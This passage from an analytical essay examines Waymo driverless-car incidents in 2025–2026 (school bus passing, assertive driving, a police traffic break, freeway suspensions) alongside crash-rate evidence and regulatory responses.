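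In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo described the test as a joint exercise to collect data on different light patterns. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). The car park was a sensible place to check whether the sensors recognised each type of bus, but it was less suited to testing the original fault, which depended on how the software predicted what other vehicles would do.

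On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, but for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

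An engineer would need to treat this case separately from the earlier ones, though it looks the same on a list of violations, because the car had stopped correctly and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Changing the courtesy feature again would not help. Waymo could instead retrain its remote assistants, show them a better picture, or have the car stay put whenever its sensors still detect a stop arm. Remote assistance is supposed to be the safeguard for situations the software finds unclear, as Sierhuis proposed at Nissan, but here it led the car to move when it had been right to wait.

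Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, one of them directly behind the Waymo. That supports Waymo's view that human drivers are a poor benchmark here. It doesn't excuse the AV, because the law still requires everyone to stop for a school bus and parents still expect it, even if drivers have come to expect that others will pass.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents fell mainly between November and March. In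 that case, the first fix was not enough, but something Waymo did afterwards may have been. However, citations are an incomplete count because they require a camera or an officer to be present, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

### More assertive driving

Waymo also changes how its cars treat people when no law or regulator requires it. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

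Human Progress' *Waymos self driving cars are suddenly behaving like New York cabbies* also quotes Schreiber, a pedestrian who was crossing in front of a Waymo on a crosswalk. It started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end, and he correctly guessed that the company had made the cars more aggressive. A regular passenger in the article liked the change. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and she now thought Waymos manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better.

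The two are describing the same adjustment from different sides. It saves time for the passenger and the drivers behind her, but gives the pedestrian less room. Human drivers often move off as soon as someone is clear, so the movement that surprised Schreiber may be close to ordinary local driving, but he had learned to expect something gentler from a Waymo. When a company changes its cars' driving style overnight, what thousands of people have learned about them becomes outdated. The company could at least warn people who regularly use the streets, as it would warn passengers about a new way to open the doors.

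An interviewer for KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) linked the new programming to abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. This is plausible for the lane changes, but an illegal U-turn could also come from a mapping error or a misread sign. Only Waymo has the records needed to determine the cause.

City agencies mostly see these cars through violations. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The weekly rate rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026, but the fleet was also growing, so this does not show that each car parked worse. The cars did repeat at least one mistake, as 577 of the tickets came from a single stretch of road near Pier 39. Other tickets were for obstructing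 traffic and blocking bike lanes, where a car stopped for its passenger's convenience forces cyclists into moving traffic.

Waymo pays its parking fines through a city programme for fleets and says it is working on its parking. The fines came to $957,008 over about a year and a half, or roughly $115 a ticket. For a company that plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000, paying the fines may be cheaper than having cars circle the block looking for a legal space.

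### When the police improvise

Police officers and fire crews often override the ordinary traffic rules with a gesture or the position of a vehicle. On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow the traffic and then hold it behind them. California Highway Patrol officers were using one to clear debris from the road.

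Accounts of the video differ in tone. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitating until the officers closed the gap, and then returning to the stopped traffic. Maxwell describes it speeding past other vehicles, coming dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point switching on its turn signal.

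During a traffic break, the lane beside a patrol car can be closed even when it is empty. Drivers have to infer this from the patrol cars weaving across the road and the other drivers hanging back. The Waymo appears to have treated the empty lane as a gap, much as the airport robot did with the space in the café queue. The officers then closed the gap, which repeated their order in a form the car could follow just by detecting obstacles. The video cannot show whether the software recognised that the officers were giving an order.

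Engineers could try to fix this by having the AV copy other drivers, but it would be hard to write a general rule for which drivers to copy in which situations. If ten cars are waiting behind two patrol cars, the AV should not be the first to go round. On the Austin street in January, however, an AV that copied other drivers would have passed the school bus.

They could also teach it that a patrol car moving slowly across several lanes is closing the road. That would cover the routine manoeuvre, which officers perform often enough for a company to collect examples and ask them what they vary. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, asks whether Waymos recognise police only when their lights are flashing. If so, the fix is fairly simple. Hand signals from an officer beside a crashed lorry will be harder to teach, because the same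 signal may mean "stop", "wait there" or "go round me" depending on where everyone is standing.

### Two freeway suspensions in a year

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited the traffic break and three Waymos that drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

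This was the second such pause in 2026. The first followed an incident in May, when a Waymo on Highway 101 drove its passenger, Elliot Slade, into a construction zone with police following. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he told ABC7 Los Angeles (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Waymo recalled the software and kept its cars off freeways for about two months. The cars returned in late July and early August with updates that included "advanced scene recognition", according to Barmann.

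The DMV concluded in November that these earlier measures had not been enough. The strength of the evidence for that depends on when the Burlingame incident happened. Paoletto describes it as recent, while Barmann appears to connect it with the video from May. If it dates from May, it can't show whether the summer update worked, and the traffic break is a different kind of problem from a row of cones. If it happened in the autumn, the update failed to do what Waymo designed it to do.

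Cones and patrol cars both replace the road's normal layout with a temporary one, and the people who put them there rely on drivers to understand why. If engineers treat cones simply as objects to avoid, the car will steer between them, even through a gap that workers left for lorries and did not expect a taxi to enter.

### What a crash record can and cannot tell

Waymo often answers complaints about its cars' conduct with its safety record. When parents in Austin objected to the school bus violations, the company told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

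The safety record is good. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Many of these reports describe minor bumps that a human driver would never report, so they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways because the cars did not yet use them without a driver.

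Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Waymo runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Vehicle behind runs into the Waymo | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
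| Involves a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result is solid, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists are based on too few crashes to show much. Waymo's own count of crashes with any reported injury is larger and more informative. It includes five crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 66 expected for human drivers, and seven with cyclists, compared with about 46.

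Of the crash types in the table, a Waymo being hit from behind has the most to do with whether other drivers can predict what the car will do. A driver following an AV may be surprised if it brakes for something she cannot see or would have ignored. In Waymo's own figures, too, its advantage among vehicle-to-vehicle crashes is smallest for this type, at 44%. The advantage would probably be smaller here even if every stop were easy to understand, because an AV can nearly always avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over an inattentive driver behind. The smaller advantage therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's braking confuses people.

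None of the encounters with school buses or patrol cars described above ended in a collision, so a crash rate does not distinguish them from uneventful driving.

Even a dangerous fault can have little effect on the total number of crashes. If one crash in a thousand involved a stopped school bus, and a software fault made those crashes ten times as likely, the total would rise by only 0.9%, which nobody could detect among 64 crashes. A school district with cameras on its buses would notice the fault within weeks.

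Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", because that average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to get hurt. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

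Avoiding crashes matters more than driving courteously and predictably, but a company can improve both, so cities do not have to choose. When a company answers a complaint about its cars' conduct with their crash record, the record may be accurate but give engineers no specific problem to fix.

### What the rules ask of a driverless car

American regulators mainly address AV conduct by enforcing traffic law after something has gone wrong. Texas requires AVs to stop for school buses, as human drivers must. Austin mails the violation notice to the vehicle's registered owner, in this case Waymo. NHTSA can then investigate whether the software has a defect, and in the school bus case it asked Waymo how it had designed the system to comply with the law.

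California went further on 1 July 2026. Under the new rules Maxwell describes, police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its AVs breaks a traffic law, for example by failing to yield to a pedestrian or by driving into an emergency scene. The company has 72 hours to report the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thinks the car endangered somebody and asks for a priority review. The DMV can respond by restricting the fleet's size, speed, operating area and driving conditions.

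The rules also require companies to staff a telephone line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and they let local officials order companies to clear an area of AVs within two minutes. A fire crew that has closed a street for the evening could use both. Neither helps much in a traffic break, because a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds and the officers are occupied with driving their patrol cars.

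The United Nations regulation on motorway driving sets a minimum gap for lane changes, which protects the driver behind but does not require anyone to consult her. Its requirement for anticipatory behaviour is vaguer and leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide what would satisfy it.

None of these requirements makes a company show that pedestrians, other drivers or police officers understood what its car was doing. California's notices come closest because they start with someone outside the car, but an officer can write one only for a violation. The car that stopped too long beside the family might not have broken any law until it moved.

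Regulators could get more out of the reports they already receive. A notice could include a line for what the officer was trying to get the car to do, which engineers would most need to know and the car's own records are least likely to contain. Federal crash reports include descriptions of events, but Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part of nearly all of them and the whole of some. They recommend banning complete redaction and requiring every company to report its mileage by month and place. Only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. With mileage from every company, a city could also calculate how often each company's cars enter emergency scenes or fail to yield, and whether a software update changed those rates.
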